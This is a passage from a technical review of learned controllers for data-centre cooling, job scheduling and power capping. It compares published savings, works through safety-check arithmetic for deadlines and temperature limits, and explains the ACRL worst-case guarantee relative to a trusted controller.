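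In tests of about a day each, cooling cost 6% less under the new controller than during a week of PID control with similar targets. It cost about 9% less when the new controller regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly. The PID controllers were cheaper when both the load and the water temperature were low. Lazic and colleagues say that longer experiments are needed to measure the savings precisely. They report how closely the room tracked its targets, but not the number of violations.

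More recent systems also learn from small changes on live sites. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes one at Equinix, which runs data centres for other businesses. A learned model recommends small changes in air temperature and humidity, and a separate gateway blocks any recommendation outside safe operating ranges and reports the rejection to the model as feedback. Equinix reports saving 900 MWh a year at a site in Frankfurt, or about 100 kW of continuous power. It doesn't describe the trial design or give the number of limit violations, so the figure is weak evidence about safety.

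### Training in a simulator

A simulator can cover conditions that are missing from a site's records and too dangerous to create on the plant. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy for halls cooled by outside air. Meta's simulator calculates temperatures, air pressures and energy use from the weather, the server load and the design of the building. The training algorithm starts from a state in the historical records, tries many airflow settings in the simulator, and trains the policy to reproduce those with the best rewards.

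Since 2021, a policy trained this way has directly controlled the airflow setpoint in one of Meta's data-centre regions. The existing building controls still apply that setpoint and manage temperature and humidity. Over the first few years, the policy reduced supply-fan energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%. Fan power varies with the cube of airflow, so a 20% cut in power needs only about 7% less air, and the change in cooling was therefore moderate.

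Meta says that temperatures "never went out of spec" and shows a temperature chart, but it does not give the number of hours, and the figures are its own. Still, a pilot lasting several years is evidence against Zhan and colleagues' view that the gap between simulators and real plants makes policies trained in simulators hardly deployable. It is less clear that a simulator would be accurate enough to train a policy that also controls valves, chillers and individual cooling units.

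Meta has since extended the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), which repeats the savings from the pilot but gives no figures for the fleet. Most of Meta's newest data centres for AI use liquid cooling, so the results for air-cooled halls do not directly apply to them.

### LC-Opt, a benchmark for liquid cooling

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated liquid-cooling system on which researchers can compare controllers. The simulation extends a detailed model of the cooling system for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A policy can set the coolant's temperature and flow, divide the coolant among groups of servers in a cabinet, and choose the temperature of the water returning from the cooling towers.

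The benchmark measures the average power of the cooling towers and how often the server groups stay between 20 and 40 °C. Its conventional controller follows rules based on ASHRAE's Guideline 36. The table shows results for two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), on a small system with five cabinets.

| What the learned policy controls | Time in range, PPO | Tower power, PPO | Time in range, SAC | Tower power, SAC |
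|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (conventional rules) | 76.9% | 237 kW | 76.9% | 237 kW |
| Towers only | 79.2% | 246 kW | 44.6% | 208 kW |
| Coolant temperature and flow only | 64.9% | 218 kW | 55.1% | 235 kW |
| Everything, most elaborate design | 95.6% | 207 kW | 84.3% | 225 kW |

The most elaborate PPO design reduced tower power by 13% and improved the temperatures, though they were still out of range 4.4% of the time, or about an hour a day. When SAC controlled only the towers, it saved almost as much power and would have looked successful on energy alone, but it left the servers outside their temperature range more than half of the time.

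Naug and colleagues also tested the best PPO design on larger systems than it had been trained on. Its time in range was 86% to 96%, compared with 68% to 83% for the conventional rules. It used 20% less tower power with 25 cabinets but 2% more with 15. In one recorded run, it sometimes gave too little coolant to a group of servers with a low heat output, and their temperature rose slightly. All the results are simulated, and Naug and colleagues plan to add chip temperatures, mixed air and liquid cooling, and more kinds of weather and workload.

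### Savings estimated from Frontier's records

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, looked for savings in Frontier's operating records. They used 49,869 ten-minute records from 2023 to train a model of the power drawn by pumps, fans and other supporting equipment, typically 0.6 to 0.8 MW. They constrained the model with basic physics, so a higher heat load or coolant flow could never lower the predicted power. Its average error on test data was 0.026 MW.

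Jadhav and Liu counted the difference as excess whenever the real plant used more power than the model predicted, and counted zero when it used less, for a total of 85.2 MWh over the year. But this method produces an excess even if the plant wastes nothing, because any imperfect model sometimes predicts too little power. If the model is equally likely to predict too much or too little, its published error rates imply a total of about 86 MWh from the low predictions alone. The estimate therefore cannot separate wasted energy from prediction error.

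They then estimated how much energy small changes would have saved. For each record, their program tested raising the coolant supply temperature by up to 1.5 °C and cutting flows by up to 10%. Guardrails rejected any change that would remove too little heat, exceed a temperature cap or reduce the temperature rise across a cooling loop too much. Without further filters, the estimated saving was 126.8 MWh. Limiting the saving in each interval to the excess found earlier reduced the total to 82.1 MWh. Excluding unfamiliar conditions, very small savings and rapid switching left only 13.4 MWh, worth about $810 a year.

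The estimates also hold the temperature of the returning coolant fixed. Suppose coolant enters at 22 °C and returns at 32 °C. If it enters at 23 °C instead, the servers still produce the same heat, so at the same flow it should return at about 33 °C. Fixing the return temperature at 32 °C makes the calculated heat load 10% too low, and part of the predicted saving may come from this error. The guardrail on heat removal limits the error but does not eliminate it.

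The guardrails are useful for screening proposed changes, and the changes that passed the filters were very small, with no flow reduced by more than 5%. But these checks used hypothetical states, and no one has run the changes on Frontier. Jadhav and Liu present the smallest estimate as order-of-magnitude guidance and call for validation in live operation.

### Measured and simulated savings

The reported savings refer to different parts of the plant, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

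| Work | Evidence | Reported saving | Temperature record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Live trial, over 2,000 hours | 14% to 21% of cooling-unit energy relative to server energy | No violations |
| Lazic and colleagues | Live tests of about a day | 6% to 9% of server-floor cooling cost | Close to targets most of the time |
| Meta | Live pilot since 2021 | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water | Within specification, by its own account |
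| Naug and colleagues | Simulation | 13% of cooling-tower power | Outside range 4.4% of the time |
| Jadhav and Liu | Estimate from past records | 13.4 to 82.1 MWh a year | Hypothetical |

Readers can't always tell from a headline figure whether a saving was measured or simulated. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026), for example, describes Penn State software that trains an AI agent in a virtual data centre. Simulated savings help a developer decide which policy to test next. A live comparison of two controllers is most convincing if they alternate over the same season.

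### What a clean trial proves

A trial without violations limits how often violations are likely to occur, but the limit may still be high. Suppose each hour has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of 2,000 hours without a violation is then (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0015, which is the 95% upper limit on the hourly rate. At that rate, there would be about 13 violations in a year of 8,760 hours.

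Dividing three by the number of trials without a violation gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the violation rate. Taken alone, the 79 hours in which Zhan and colleagues' policy controlled all the cooling units in a room would be consistent with more than 300 violations a year. A site would need about three years without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a year, and about 30 years to show that it is below one in ten years.

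Hours on a real site are not independent, because a hot afternoon or a busy day affects many hours together. If days are independent, 2,000 hours provide only about 83 trials. The upper bound is then about 13 days a year with a violation, and each of those days could include many hours in violation. Hours from a single season are even weaker evidence, because a hundred winter days without a violation show little about safety in a heatwave. Zhan and colleagues' trial covered several seasons, but it combined two rooms and different numbers of controlled units, so its hours do not all test the same system.

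Rare faults are an even bigger problem. If a chiller fails once every five years on average, it has less than a 5% chance of failing during a 2,000-hour trial, so the trial would probably end without showing how the policy responds to a failure.

### Testing the rare cases deliberately

Away from the live plant, an operator can create rare conditions instead of waiting for them. The safest order is to begin in a simulator, continue on a test bed and then run limited tests on the live plant with a conventional controller ready to take over.

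| Test | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | Stop one cooling unit, or jam a valve at 30% while the policy requests 80% | Whether the policy uses the remaining equipment in time |
| Sensor error | Make a sensor read 3 °C too low, then freeze its reading | Whether a false reading leads the policy to cut cooling |
| Extreme weather | Simulate several days hotter than any in the records | What the policy does when the chiller reaches its maximum output |
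| Load surge | Raise server power from half to full within one control period | Whether smoothing or a slow control period delays the response |

Each test should record the highest temperature, the time spent above the limit and the time to recover. Each test should also be run with the conventional controller, because some faults would overheat the room under any control. Some tests should combine conditions, because a policy that copes with a hot day and with a failed fan separately may not cope with both at once.

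Zhan and colleagues reported how the policy handled a large swing in load. In Room B, the power of one server rack dropped sharply and later rose again while the policy controlled one cooling unit and a PID controller ran another. The policy adjusted promptly, whereas the PID controller left its fan speed unchanged and barely moved its valve. This shows that the policy responds to load, but it is a mild test of safety because the swing involved one rack in a large room and the other cooling units were also running.

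Other published evidence is less direct. LC-Opt's tests used a load and weather sequence that was absent from training, and Meta says that simulating conditions beyond its historical records makes its policy more reliable in unusual events. Lazic and colleagues made their controller less sensitive to failed sensors by using the median reading of each local group. If three sensors should all read 25 °C, the median is still correct when one reads 20 °C, but it drops to 20 °C when two do.

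Deliberate tests can provide much stronger evidence about rare faults than ordinary operation. If a policy passes 100 independent tests in which a chiller fails, the 95% upper limit on its chance of failing such a test is about 3%. If real chillers fail once every five years, this implies at most one resulting emergency in about 170 years. At an hour per test, collecting this evidence takes 100 hours. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real failures in their timing, weather and load, because repeating the same simulated failure 100 times under the same conditions provides little more evidence than one test.

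## Scheduling jobs under power limits and deadlines

A scheduler that postpones a job still has to run it later. The backlog, meaning the energy that all postponed jobs still need, can grow until the site has too little power to finish them on time. At least one job will then miss its deadline, even if that deadline is still hours away. A cooling mistake, by contrast, has no further effect once the policy has corrected it and the excess heat has left the hall.

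### The last safe moment to stop deferring

Each hour, a site defers jobs that need 2 MWh, all due at hour 8. After powering its other work, it has 4 MW left for this backlog. If it defers jobs for six hours, the backlog reaches 12 MWh, but the site can supply only 8 MWh in the remaining two hours, so a third of the work will be late.

The site has to stop deferring when

backlog = spare power × time left.

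After t hours the backlog is 2t MWh, and the site can run 4 × (8 − t) MWh of work before the deadline at hour 8. The two are equal when t is 5 hours 20 minutes. The backlog is then about 10.7 MWh, and running at 4 MW for the remaining 2 hours 40 minutes is just enough to clear it. If the site keeps deferring jobs after that point, it can no longer finish them all on time, but no job is late until hour 8. A monitor that counts missed deadlines would therefore raise the alarm 2 hours 40 minutes too late.

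The last safe moment comes earlier if the site has less power than expected.

| Conditions | Last safe moment |
|---|---|
| As above | 5 h 20 min |
| Only 3 MW of spare power | 4 h 48 min |
| A later grid emergency removes all spare power for one hour | 4 h 40 min |
| New jobs due at hour 8 keep arriving and share the 4 MW | 4 h |

A check that covers only the next 15-minute control period would let the site defer work until 7:45. A shield rules out actions that make a later violation unavoidable, so it has to include the backlog in the state. At 5:00, waiting another period would raise the backlog to 10.5 MWh and leave enough time to complete 11 MWh of work, so the shield permits it. At 5:15, waiting would raise the backlog to 11 MWh and leave enough time to complete only 10 MWh, so the shield makes the site start work.

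If jobs have different deadlines, the work due by each deadline must fit into the spare energy available before it. Meeting this condition may not be enough, because some jobs cannot be divided. A job due at hour 8 that takes three hours on the fastest server must start by hour 5, however much power is free.

A conventional planner can build deadlines into its schedule. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization for Coordinated AI Datacenter Scheduling*, by Zhang, Yan and colleagues, describes a planner that sets, a day ahead, what fraction of each hour's incoming work to run in each later hour. The fractions must add up to one and be zero after the longest permitted delay, so all the work is scheduled within that delay. In a simulation, the planner moved work submitted at hour 8, when electricity prices were rising, to hours 20 to 22.

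The plan also commits the site to a power level for each hour and limits the average excess in the worst 5% of cases. The simulation had only ten samples of demand, so this limit depended mainly on the highest sample, plus an allowance for errors in the data. The main attraction of a learned scheduler is that it can react to jobs that arrive unexpectedly during the day, which such a plan cannot do.

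### Choosing jobs and servers

In *Energy-Efficient Task Scheduling for Data Centers via Dual-agent Constrained Semi-MDP Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ye and Strbac divide the scheduling decision between two policies. The first picks a job from a queue of up to ten, or stops, and the second assigns that job to a server or makes no assignment. They repeat this until the queue is empty or one of them stops, and start again in the next 15-minute period. With five servers, a single policy that placed all ten jobs at once would have to choose among about 60 million combinations (6¹⁰), while the two policies choose among 11 and 6 options at a time.

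The state contains the electricity price, each server's free capacity, and each job's arrival time, deadline, running time and processor needs. The reward is the negative of the electricity cost for servers and cooling.

The method treats server capacity as a hard constraint and deadlines as a soft one. A shield removes every server that lacks enough free processors for the job. A second neural network, the constraint network, estimates how much lateness each choice will lead to, and jobs with a higher estimate are meant to get priority.

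The measure of lateness can miss a late job because it averages the job's running time over all available servers. If a job would take one hour on a fast server and three on a slow one, the average is two hours. With two hours left before the deadline, the measure shows no lateness, but the job finishes an hour late if the second policy picks the slow server.

The published priority formula also looks questionable. It multiplies each job's estimated value by a weight that grows with urgency, then picks the job with the highest result. Values based on costs are normally negative, so the formula can favour less urgent jobs. If two jobs each have a value of −10 and their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, they score −7 and −3, and the formula picks the less urgent one. The software may avoid this, for example by shifting the values above zero.

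The experiments used jobs recorded at Alibaba in 2020, with 4 to 10 arriving in each period, and real electricity prices. Training used 500 simulated scenarios and testing used 100. An exact solver found a minimum average cost of $107.22 a day, and the table shows how far each method exceeded it.

| Method | Cost above the minimum |
|---|---|
| First in, first out | 28.65% |
| Genetic algorithm | 14.17% |
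| Branching Q-network | 12.87% |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 6.16% |
| Two policies without the safety mechanisms | 3.85% |
| Two policies with the safety mechanisms | 1.07% |

The full method cost about 21% less than running jobs in order of arrival. Its final lateness was 0.18, within the tolerance of 0.25 (one 15-minute period), compared with 1.11 without the safety mechanisms. The safety mechanisms reduced both cost and lateness, which is unusual and may mean that they also made learning easier.

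Running jobs in order of arrival also kept lateness within the tolerance, so the benefit of learning was a lower cost. Zhang, Ye and Strbac did not run the scheduler on real machines. They also did not model a limit on the site's total power, so the shield would not prevent a power emergency.

### Why a policy may learn never to run a job

A simulator usually divides training into episodes, such as single days, and adds up the rewards in each. If an episode ends at midnight, a job that is still waiting then and has a later deadline has used no electricity and incurred no penalty. The policy can therefore earn the highest reward by never running deferrable jobs, although on a real site they would still be waiting the next morning.

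Discounting future rewards creates a similar bias. With a discount factor of 0.95 per 15-minute period, a cost eight hours away counts for 19% of its value (0.95³²). A job that uses $1 of electricity then appears to cost 19 cents if it waits eight hours, even if the price of electricity never changes.

Wang and Nguyen (2026), in *EA*, avoid discounting and instead maximise the total reward over an episode of fixed length. They use two measures to stop the policy from exploiting the end of the episode:

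1. The policy is stationary, which means that it cannot take into account how much of the episode is left. If the queue, weather and solar power are the same on the first and last evenings, it must act in the same way.
2. The episode covers several daily cycles. If postponing every job saves $50 on the last evening but causes $500 in late penalties after each earlier evening, the policy loses by doing so.

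They also changed how the algorithm credits actions. Many algorithms credit each action with all the reward that follows it until the end of the episode, so early actions have much larger totals than late ones and influence training more, although an action's position in an artificial episode should not matter. Crediting every action with the whole episode's reward raised the average test reward from −117.2 to −86.1. Subtracting the average reward of other runs with the same weather and jobs, which removes some of the effect of luck, raised it further to −84.6.

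Episode length had a much larger effect. Wang and Nguyen trained six policies for each length, using job records from Google, plus weather and solar data from their own small data centre.

| Episode length | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Half a day | −7,506.3 |
| 1 day | −112.0 |
| 1.5 days | −89.0 |
| 2 days | −86.7 |
| 3 days | −84.6 |

A further test showed that repetition of daily patterns mattered more than episode length. Half a day of data was stretched to fill three days, so the episode was long but no daily pattern repeated. When jobs had 72 hours to finish, as long as the episode, none of the trained policies ran any jobs. With 36-hour deadlines, the policies still postponed jobs very aggressively, even though late jobs now incurred penalties during training. Policies trained on three daily cycles compressed into half a day learned to schedule properly.

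Episodes of several days are long enough for jobs that are due within a day. Jobs with longer deadlines or small late penalties may need longer episodes, because the penalties have to outweigh what the policy saves at the end of the episode.

The same error can distort a test of a finished policy. In the example with 2 MWh of deferred work an hour, a test that stopped after five hours would show a saving of 10 MWh, but the work requiring that energy would still be in the queue. A fair comparison must run until each controller has cleared its queue, or add the energy needed to finish the remaining work.

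### Setting a power cap without seeing the jobs

Data-centre energy managers often cannot choose which jobs run. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Power Capping Scheme for Cloud Data Centers* that security reasons may prevent energy managers from seeing job details, even within one cloud company. In their scheme, a policy sets only a power cap, and the existing job scheduler determines how to stay below it.

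The policy chooses a power cap between 0% and 100% in steps of one percentage point. It observes the time, the electricity price, the current cap, the actual power, the total computing resources that unfinished jobs still need, and the total lateness of overdue jobs. The reward subtracts the cost of electricity, a penalty for lateness and a penalty for lowering the cap. The power cap is a hard constraint for the scheduler, while deadlines are soft constraints on the policy.

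This state omits the information needed to find the last safe moment. Lateness stays at zero until a job has missed its deadline, and the total for unfinished jobs does not include when they are due. A backlog of 12 MWh due in two hours therefore looks the same as one due in twelve. The policy may learn typical deadlines from the time of day, but it could still delay an unusual batch of urgent jobs for too long. The scheduler could instead report how much work is due within the next one, two, four and eight hours, without revealing individual jobs.

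Sun and colleagues use model-based reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to predict how the plant will respond:

1. The policy sets caps and records how the scheduler responds.
2. A neural network learns to predict the response.
3. This network generates artificial experience, such as the likely lateness after a 60% cap.
4. The policy trains on the real and artificial experience together.

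The method thus needs fewer trials on the real system. It also estimates the whole range of possible rewards for each cap, but chooses the cap with the highest average reward. It can therefore choose a cap that occasionally causes a severe backlog if that cap saves enough money on other days.

The tests used a simulator with job arrivals based on Alibaba's records and electricity prices from the PJM grid. Capping reduced energy costs but slightly increased missed deadlines under all four job schedulers tested. It saved more with schedulers that considered deadlines or energy than with those that ran jobs in order of arrival or in rotation. The learned policy also had lower costs and fewer missed deadlines than both a rule-based method and a forecast-based one adapted from Google's carbon-aware computing. Sun and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in charts, without giving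 percentages.

The method trained 2.17 times as fast as proximal policy optimisation, and the two methods' final rewards differed by 6.47%. It also recovered faster than the other learning methods when the simulation suddenly switched to different jobs and a different scheduler.

Halving the penalty for missed deadlines significantly increased the number missed. A penalty that grew with the delay led to the fewest missed deadlines but raised the total cost. The mathematical guarantee limits how far the policy's long-term reward can fall below the best possible, but it does not limit missed deadlines. The bound multiplies the largest model error by 1/(1 − γ)², among other factors, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, that term alone is 10,000.

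### Controlling jobs and cooling together

A job scheduler can overestimate its spare power if it does not account for cooling. In the deferral example, suppose the 4 MW has to supply both the servers and their cooling. At a PUE of 1.18, the servers get only about 3.4 MW, and the last safe moment moves from 5:20 to about 5:02. A separate cooling controller has no information that the scheduler is about to start several megawatts of postponed work. A single policy that controls both could cool the hall in advance or start the jobs earlier.

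Qiu (2026), in *Grid-Interactive Hyperscale Data Centers*, combines a learned policy for jobs and cooling with a shield meant to guarantee that temperatures stay within limits during training and use. In a detailed simulation, the system used 18% to 25% less electricity than the baseline controllers and cut temperature violations by over 90%, while still meeting its service agreements. The shield apparently did not prevent every violation, which suggests that its guarantee depended on a model that was sometimes wrong. The policy has not controlled a real site.

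Wang and Nguyen tested joint control of cooling and servers on real equipment. Every five minutes, their policy chooses between air conditioning and outside air, sets the fan speed for outside air, decides how many servers stay on, and reserves some of them for urgent jobs. The reward falls with energy cost, late jobs, and temperatures outside 10 to 30 °C. In simulation, the policy drew 16.2% less energy from the grid than the group's earlier learned controller. The highest temperature was 30.2 °C, compared with 30.8 °C for the earlier controller.

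They then installed the policy at Parasol, a small data centre with two racks, more than 20 servers and up to 3.2 kW of solar power. They had trained it in a simulator fitted to over a year of the site's data, but the temperature still often exceeded 32 °C in the hottest hours. The simulator checked the temperature only at the start of each five-minute period. The air conditioner's compressor took three minutes to start, so the hall could overheat between checks. After they added a model of the highest temperature in each period to the training penalty, the policy kept the hall below its limit on the days they present from a month-long trial.

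The policy also made a scheduling mistake during the month. One large job needed eight processor cores, but smaller jobs kept taking cores as they became free. In the simulator, a job that had waited too long blocked all others until it could start, so jobs were late only when the queue was too long. The policy had therefore learned to release more jobs when one was late. At Parasol, the extra jobs took cores the large job needed and delayed it further. A shield based on the same simulator would have permitted this, since releasing more jobs was the right response in the simulator.

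### How language-model services reduce their power

A service that answers users' questions can't postpone them for hours, but it can answer more slowly, reject some requests or use less energy per answer. PowerSlider, from Li and colleagues, makes such adjustments during demand-response events. It uses mathematical optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, but a learned policy that sets a site's power cap could rely on such a system to enforce it.

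PowerSlider divides the work among three groups of graphics processors. The first reads the user's prompt, the second generates the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and the third writes the answer. Reading a prompt takes a lot of computation, so slowing the processors' clock reduces output almost in proportion. Writing an answer is mostly waiting for data from memory, so when few requests ran together, the clock on the processors tested could drop from 1,410 to about 810 MHz with little loss of output. This roughly halved the power.

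The system also sorts requests by how long they can wait. Urgent requests have strict time limits, and best-effort requests only have to finish within 24 hours. A flexible class falls between them, and its users agree to slower answers for a limited part of each event. For example, the contract might allow up to twice the normal delay for at most 40% of the event.

When the power cap changes, the optimiser calculates how much service each group and class would lose per watt saved. If saving 20 kW by slowing the answer group delays 1% of requests, but saving the same amount in the prompt group delays 10%, the optimiser slows the answer group first. It computes a new solution in 7.7 milliseconds. Power reductions of up to about 15% to 20% take effect within a second, while deeper ones may require moving processors between groups, which takes about five minutes. Both are fast enough for a programme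 that gives ten minutes' notice.

Processors still draw about 40% of their normal power at their lowest clock speed. To cut power further, PowerSlider moves the work to fewer processors and switches off the rest.

The optimiser's estimates can be wrong, so PowerSlider also programs a power limit into every processor. An error then slows the service, but the cluster exceeds its cap for at most a fraction of a second. Staying under the cap matters for the grid and also avoids penalties. The PG&E programme described earlier charges $6 for every kilowatt-hour above the agreed level, so exceeding it by 10 MW for an hour would cost $60,000.

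The table shows the share of urgent and flexible requests that met their time limits. The "best alternative" is whichever of five other systems performed best in each test.

| Test | Cut in power | PowerSlider | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without hidden reasoning | 60% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Reasoning models under heavy load | 30% | 78.3% | 47.6% |
| Replay of a Californian grid emergency, lowest point | 59% | 54% or at least 98% | below 7% |

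For the grid emergency, the paper's abstract gives a low of 54% and a daily average of 92%, but its detailed results give at least 98% throughout. The higher figure is not reliable enough for planning until this discrepancy is resolved.

In the heavy-load test, two of the alternatives met only 63% of time limits even at full power, so the cluster was already close to overload. Power reductions of 5% to 20%, the usual range in grid programmes, had almost no effect on service in the tests. At most 27.5% of flexible requests exceeded their agreed delay, compared with the 30% that the contract allowed, and most of those were requests that the system had turned away.

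Li and colleagues ran the system on a cluster of fewer than eight servers and simulated larger clusters of 64 to 512 processors. For a small cluster, the simulator matched the measured share of requests served on time to within 4%. In the replay of the emergency, power exceeded the cap by about 0.5% in 4% of the seconds during events. This happened when the cap was falling fastest. The programmed power limits are meant to prevent this on real hardware.

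Best-effort requests can still build up. In the heavy-load test, PowerSlider completed 54% of them during the 30% cut, while the best alternative completed none. If the remaining 46% had to wait until a six-hour event ended, the system would then have nearly three hours' worth of normal best-effort work to catch up on, on top of new requests. A second event on the same day could make the 24-hour deadline impossible to meet.

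Another option is to run the models at lower numerical precision. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the memory for a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 GB to about 35 GB and lowers the energy per answer, but it also reduces accuracy somewhat. Du, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility*, plan when to load these low-precision versions and which requests to send to them. In their case studies, this lowered total operating costs by 31.8% without reducing the amount of text generated. The low-precision version has to be loaded before it can serve requests, so a site with ten minutes' notice needs to have it ready.

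### Why colocation operators have fewer options

A colocation operator cannot postpone jobs, move them to another server, slow the processors or switch to a smaller model, because its tenants own the servers. It usually does not know the jobs' deadlines either, so it cannot calculate how long they can safely be deferred. Sun and colleagues note that privacy restrictions can limit even a cloud operator's control over its customers' jobs.

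An operator can set a power cap without details about the jobs, but the cap works only if the scheduler keeps power use below it. In a colocation site, the tenant controls the scheduler. If the tenant ignores the cap, the operator may have no direct way to enforce it except disconnecting racks, which causes the outage the cap was meant to prevent.

The operator still controls cooling, batteries and generators, but reducing cooling may not save enough power. Suppose a site draws 100 MW, of which 90 MW goes to tenants' servers, and has to cut 15 MW during a grid emergency. Cooling and electrical losses account for only 10 MW, so switching off all the cooling would not be enough. A 25 MWh battery could supply 15 MW for 1 hour 40 minutes, but some events last up to six hours. Once the battery ran out, the operator would have to run generators or persuade tenants to reduce their load.

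A data-centre operator could agree on emergency power reductions with its tenants in advance, for example by offering a lower price to those who accept a cap at short notice. Each tenant would report how much power it could give up and for how long, and would use its own scheduler to choose which jobs to delay. A learned policy could then decide which offers to use, but it would depend on the tenants' estimates. If a tenant promised to cut 5 MW for two hours without allowing for its backlog, it might have to withdraw the reduction halfway through the emergency.

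## Worst-case guarantees relative to a trusted controller

The shields and schedulers described so far are only as reliable as their models of the plant and its jobs. An operator without an accurate model can seek a more modest guarantee, that a learned policy never does much worse than the conventional controller already running the site. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, ACRL, that guarantees this at every step of every run, including the first day of learning. The guarantee requires the operator to know how strongly the plant can react to a change in its controls.

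### What ACRL guarantees

In each control period, the site incurs a cost, such as the number of degrees above a temperature limit or a penalty for unfinished jobs. J_h is the policy's total cost from the start of a run up to step h. J_h† is the total that the trusted controller would have incurred by then, given the same weather and the same jobs. ACRL guarantees that

J_h ≤ (1 + λ) J_h† + hb

at every step h. The operator chooses λ, which allows a proportional increase over the controller's cost, and b, which adds a fixed allowance per step. Suppose both are 0.1 and the controller would have accumulated a cost of 10 after eight steps. The policy's cost may then be at most 1.1 × 10 + 8 × 0.1, or 11.8.

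This limit applies to each day separately, unlike a limit on average cost. It also applies throughout the day, so the policy cannot exceed its allowance in the morning and make up for it in the evening.

### A cost that nobody observes

The site's records never contain J_h†, because only one controller can run the plant at a time. If the policy supplies warmer air at 10:00, the hall at 10:15 is warmer than it would have been under the trusted controller. Software can still calculate what the trusted controller would do in the hall as it is now, but not how warm the hall would be if that controller had been in charge all day.

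ACRL therefore works with a bound on the difference between the two costs. The bound depends on four quantities that the operator must know in advance:

- L_c, the most that the cost can change when the state or the action changes by one unit
- L_f, the most that the next state can change when the present state or action changes by one unit
- L_π, the most that the trusted controller's action can change when the state changes by one unit
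- p(k), the largest share of a difference in state that can remain after the trusted controller has run the plant for k steps.

L_c, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants, each an upper limit on how steeply a function can rise or fall. The function p describes how quickly disturbances fade.

The proof compares the real run with a series of hypothetical runs in which the policy acts for some number of steps before the trusted controller takes over. Runs with handovers after five and six steps, for example, differ in a single action, so the four quantities limit how far apart they can drift. Adding up the differences between consecutive runs bounds the gap between the real run and one in which the controller acted throughout.

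If the policy's action differs from the controller's by a distance d, the cost in that step can rise by at most L_c × d. After k further steps, the effect is at most

L_c × (1 + L_π) × L_f × p(k − 1) × d.

The factor 1 + L_π appears because a changed state affects the cost both directly and through the controller's response. Over the rest of the run, these effects add up to Γ × d, where Γ is the overall sensitivity.

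Suppose L_c and L_π are 1, L_f is 0.5, and differences halve with every step. A departure of one unit can add 1 to the cost in the present step, then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on in later steps, so Γ is about 3 over a long run. If 90% of a difference remained after each step, Γ would be about 11. The policy therefore has to stay closer to a trusted controller that removes disturbances more slowly.

### Projection and the budget for departures

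ACRL keeps a running budget D for departures from the trusted controller. It starts at λε + b, where ε is the lowest cost that any step can have. In every control period, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the trusted controller's action for the present state of the plant.
2. It divides D by Γ to get the permitted distance from that action.
3. If the policy's proposal lies within this distance, the plant carries it out. Otherwise, ACRL replaces it with the closest action that does.
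4. It observes the cost and updates D.

For example, suppose the controller would supply air at 22 °C and the policy proposes 25 °C. If the permitted distance is 0.5 °C, the plant supplies air at 22.5 °C. Unlike the model-based projection described earlier, ACRL does not predict the temperature and only limits how far the action can be from the controller's.

The update uses whichever of two values is larger. One comes from simple bookkeeping:

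new D = old D + λε + b − Γ × distance used.

The other uses the costs observed so far:

new D = λε + b + Σ [(1 + λ) × lowest possible controller cost − actual cost − later effects of the departure],

where the sum covers all past steps. The lowest possible controller cost is the actual cost minus the most that the policy's departures could have added, and it is never less than ε.

The observed costs matter most when λ is above zero. Suppose λ is 1, b is 0.1, ε is 0, and a departure of one unit changes only the current cost, by at most 1. In step 1 the policy departs by 0.1 and the cost is 2. The controller's cost must have been at least 1.9, so the guarantee allows at least 3.8 for that step, plus the allowance b. The new budget is 1.9, whereas bookkeeping without the observed costs would give 0.1. The published formula is also stricter than necessary, because it counts b only for the coming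 step, although the guarantee includes b for past steps too.

The policy cannot use more than D in any step, so the budget never becomes negative. Copying the trusted controller is therefore always permitted, which means ACRL always has at least one allowed action. The one-step projection described earlier does not guarantee this.

Projection works with any policy, even an untrained one. The learning part of ACRL only tries to raise the reward. It keeps a set of plant models that fit the data so far, selects the one with the highest predicted reward, and calculates the best policy for that model, taking into account how projection will change each action. The state includes D and the whole history of costs and departures so that the policy can account for its budget. By the end of a day with 96 control periods, that history contains 190 numbers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this growth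 is a problem for long runs and suggest summarising the history.

### A large departure late in the run

The simplest case shows how the budget accumulates. Let λ be 0 and b be 0.1, and suppose that a departure of one unit changes the cost by at most one unit and has no effect on later steps. Γ is then 1, so the permitted distance equals the budget. If the policy copies the trusted controller until it finally departs, the distance grows by 0.1 per step:

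| Step | Time into the run, at 15 minutes per step | Permitted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 h 15 min | 0.5 |
| 20 | 5 hours | 2.0 |
| 96 | 24 hours | 9.6 |

Now let the action be the supply-air temperature and the cost be the number of degrees by which the hall exceeds 32 °C. The trusted controller holds the hall at 32 °C all day, so its cost is zero. In step 20 the policy may supply air 2 °C warmer, which raises the hall to 34 °C. The policy's total cost is then 2.0, the maximum the guarantee allows by that step (20 × 0.1). If the policy had waited until the last period of the day, it could have heated the hall to 41.6 °C without breaking the guarantee.

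The same thing happens with electrical power. If the cost is the number of megawatts above the site's limit, the policy may exceed the limit by 2 MW in step 20. A circuit breaker trips on the present overload, even if the load was low for the preceding five hours.

Other methods that limit a running total also let unused allowance accumulate. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) studies repeated choices whose total cost must never exceed a fixed allowance per round multiplied by the number of rounds so far. With an allowance of 1 per round, a learner that incurs no cost for nine rounds can incur a cost of up to 10 in the tenth.

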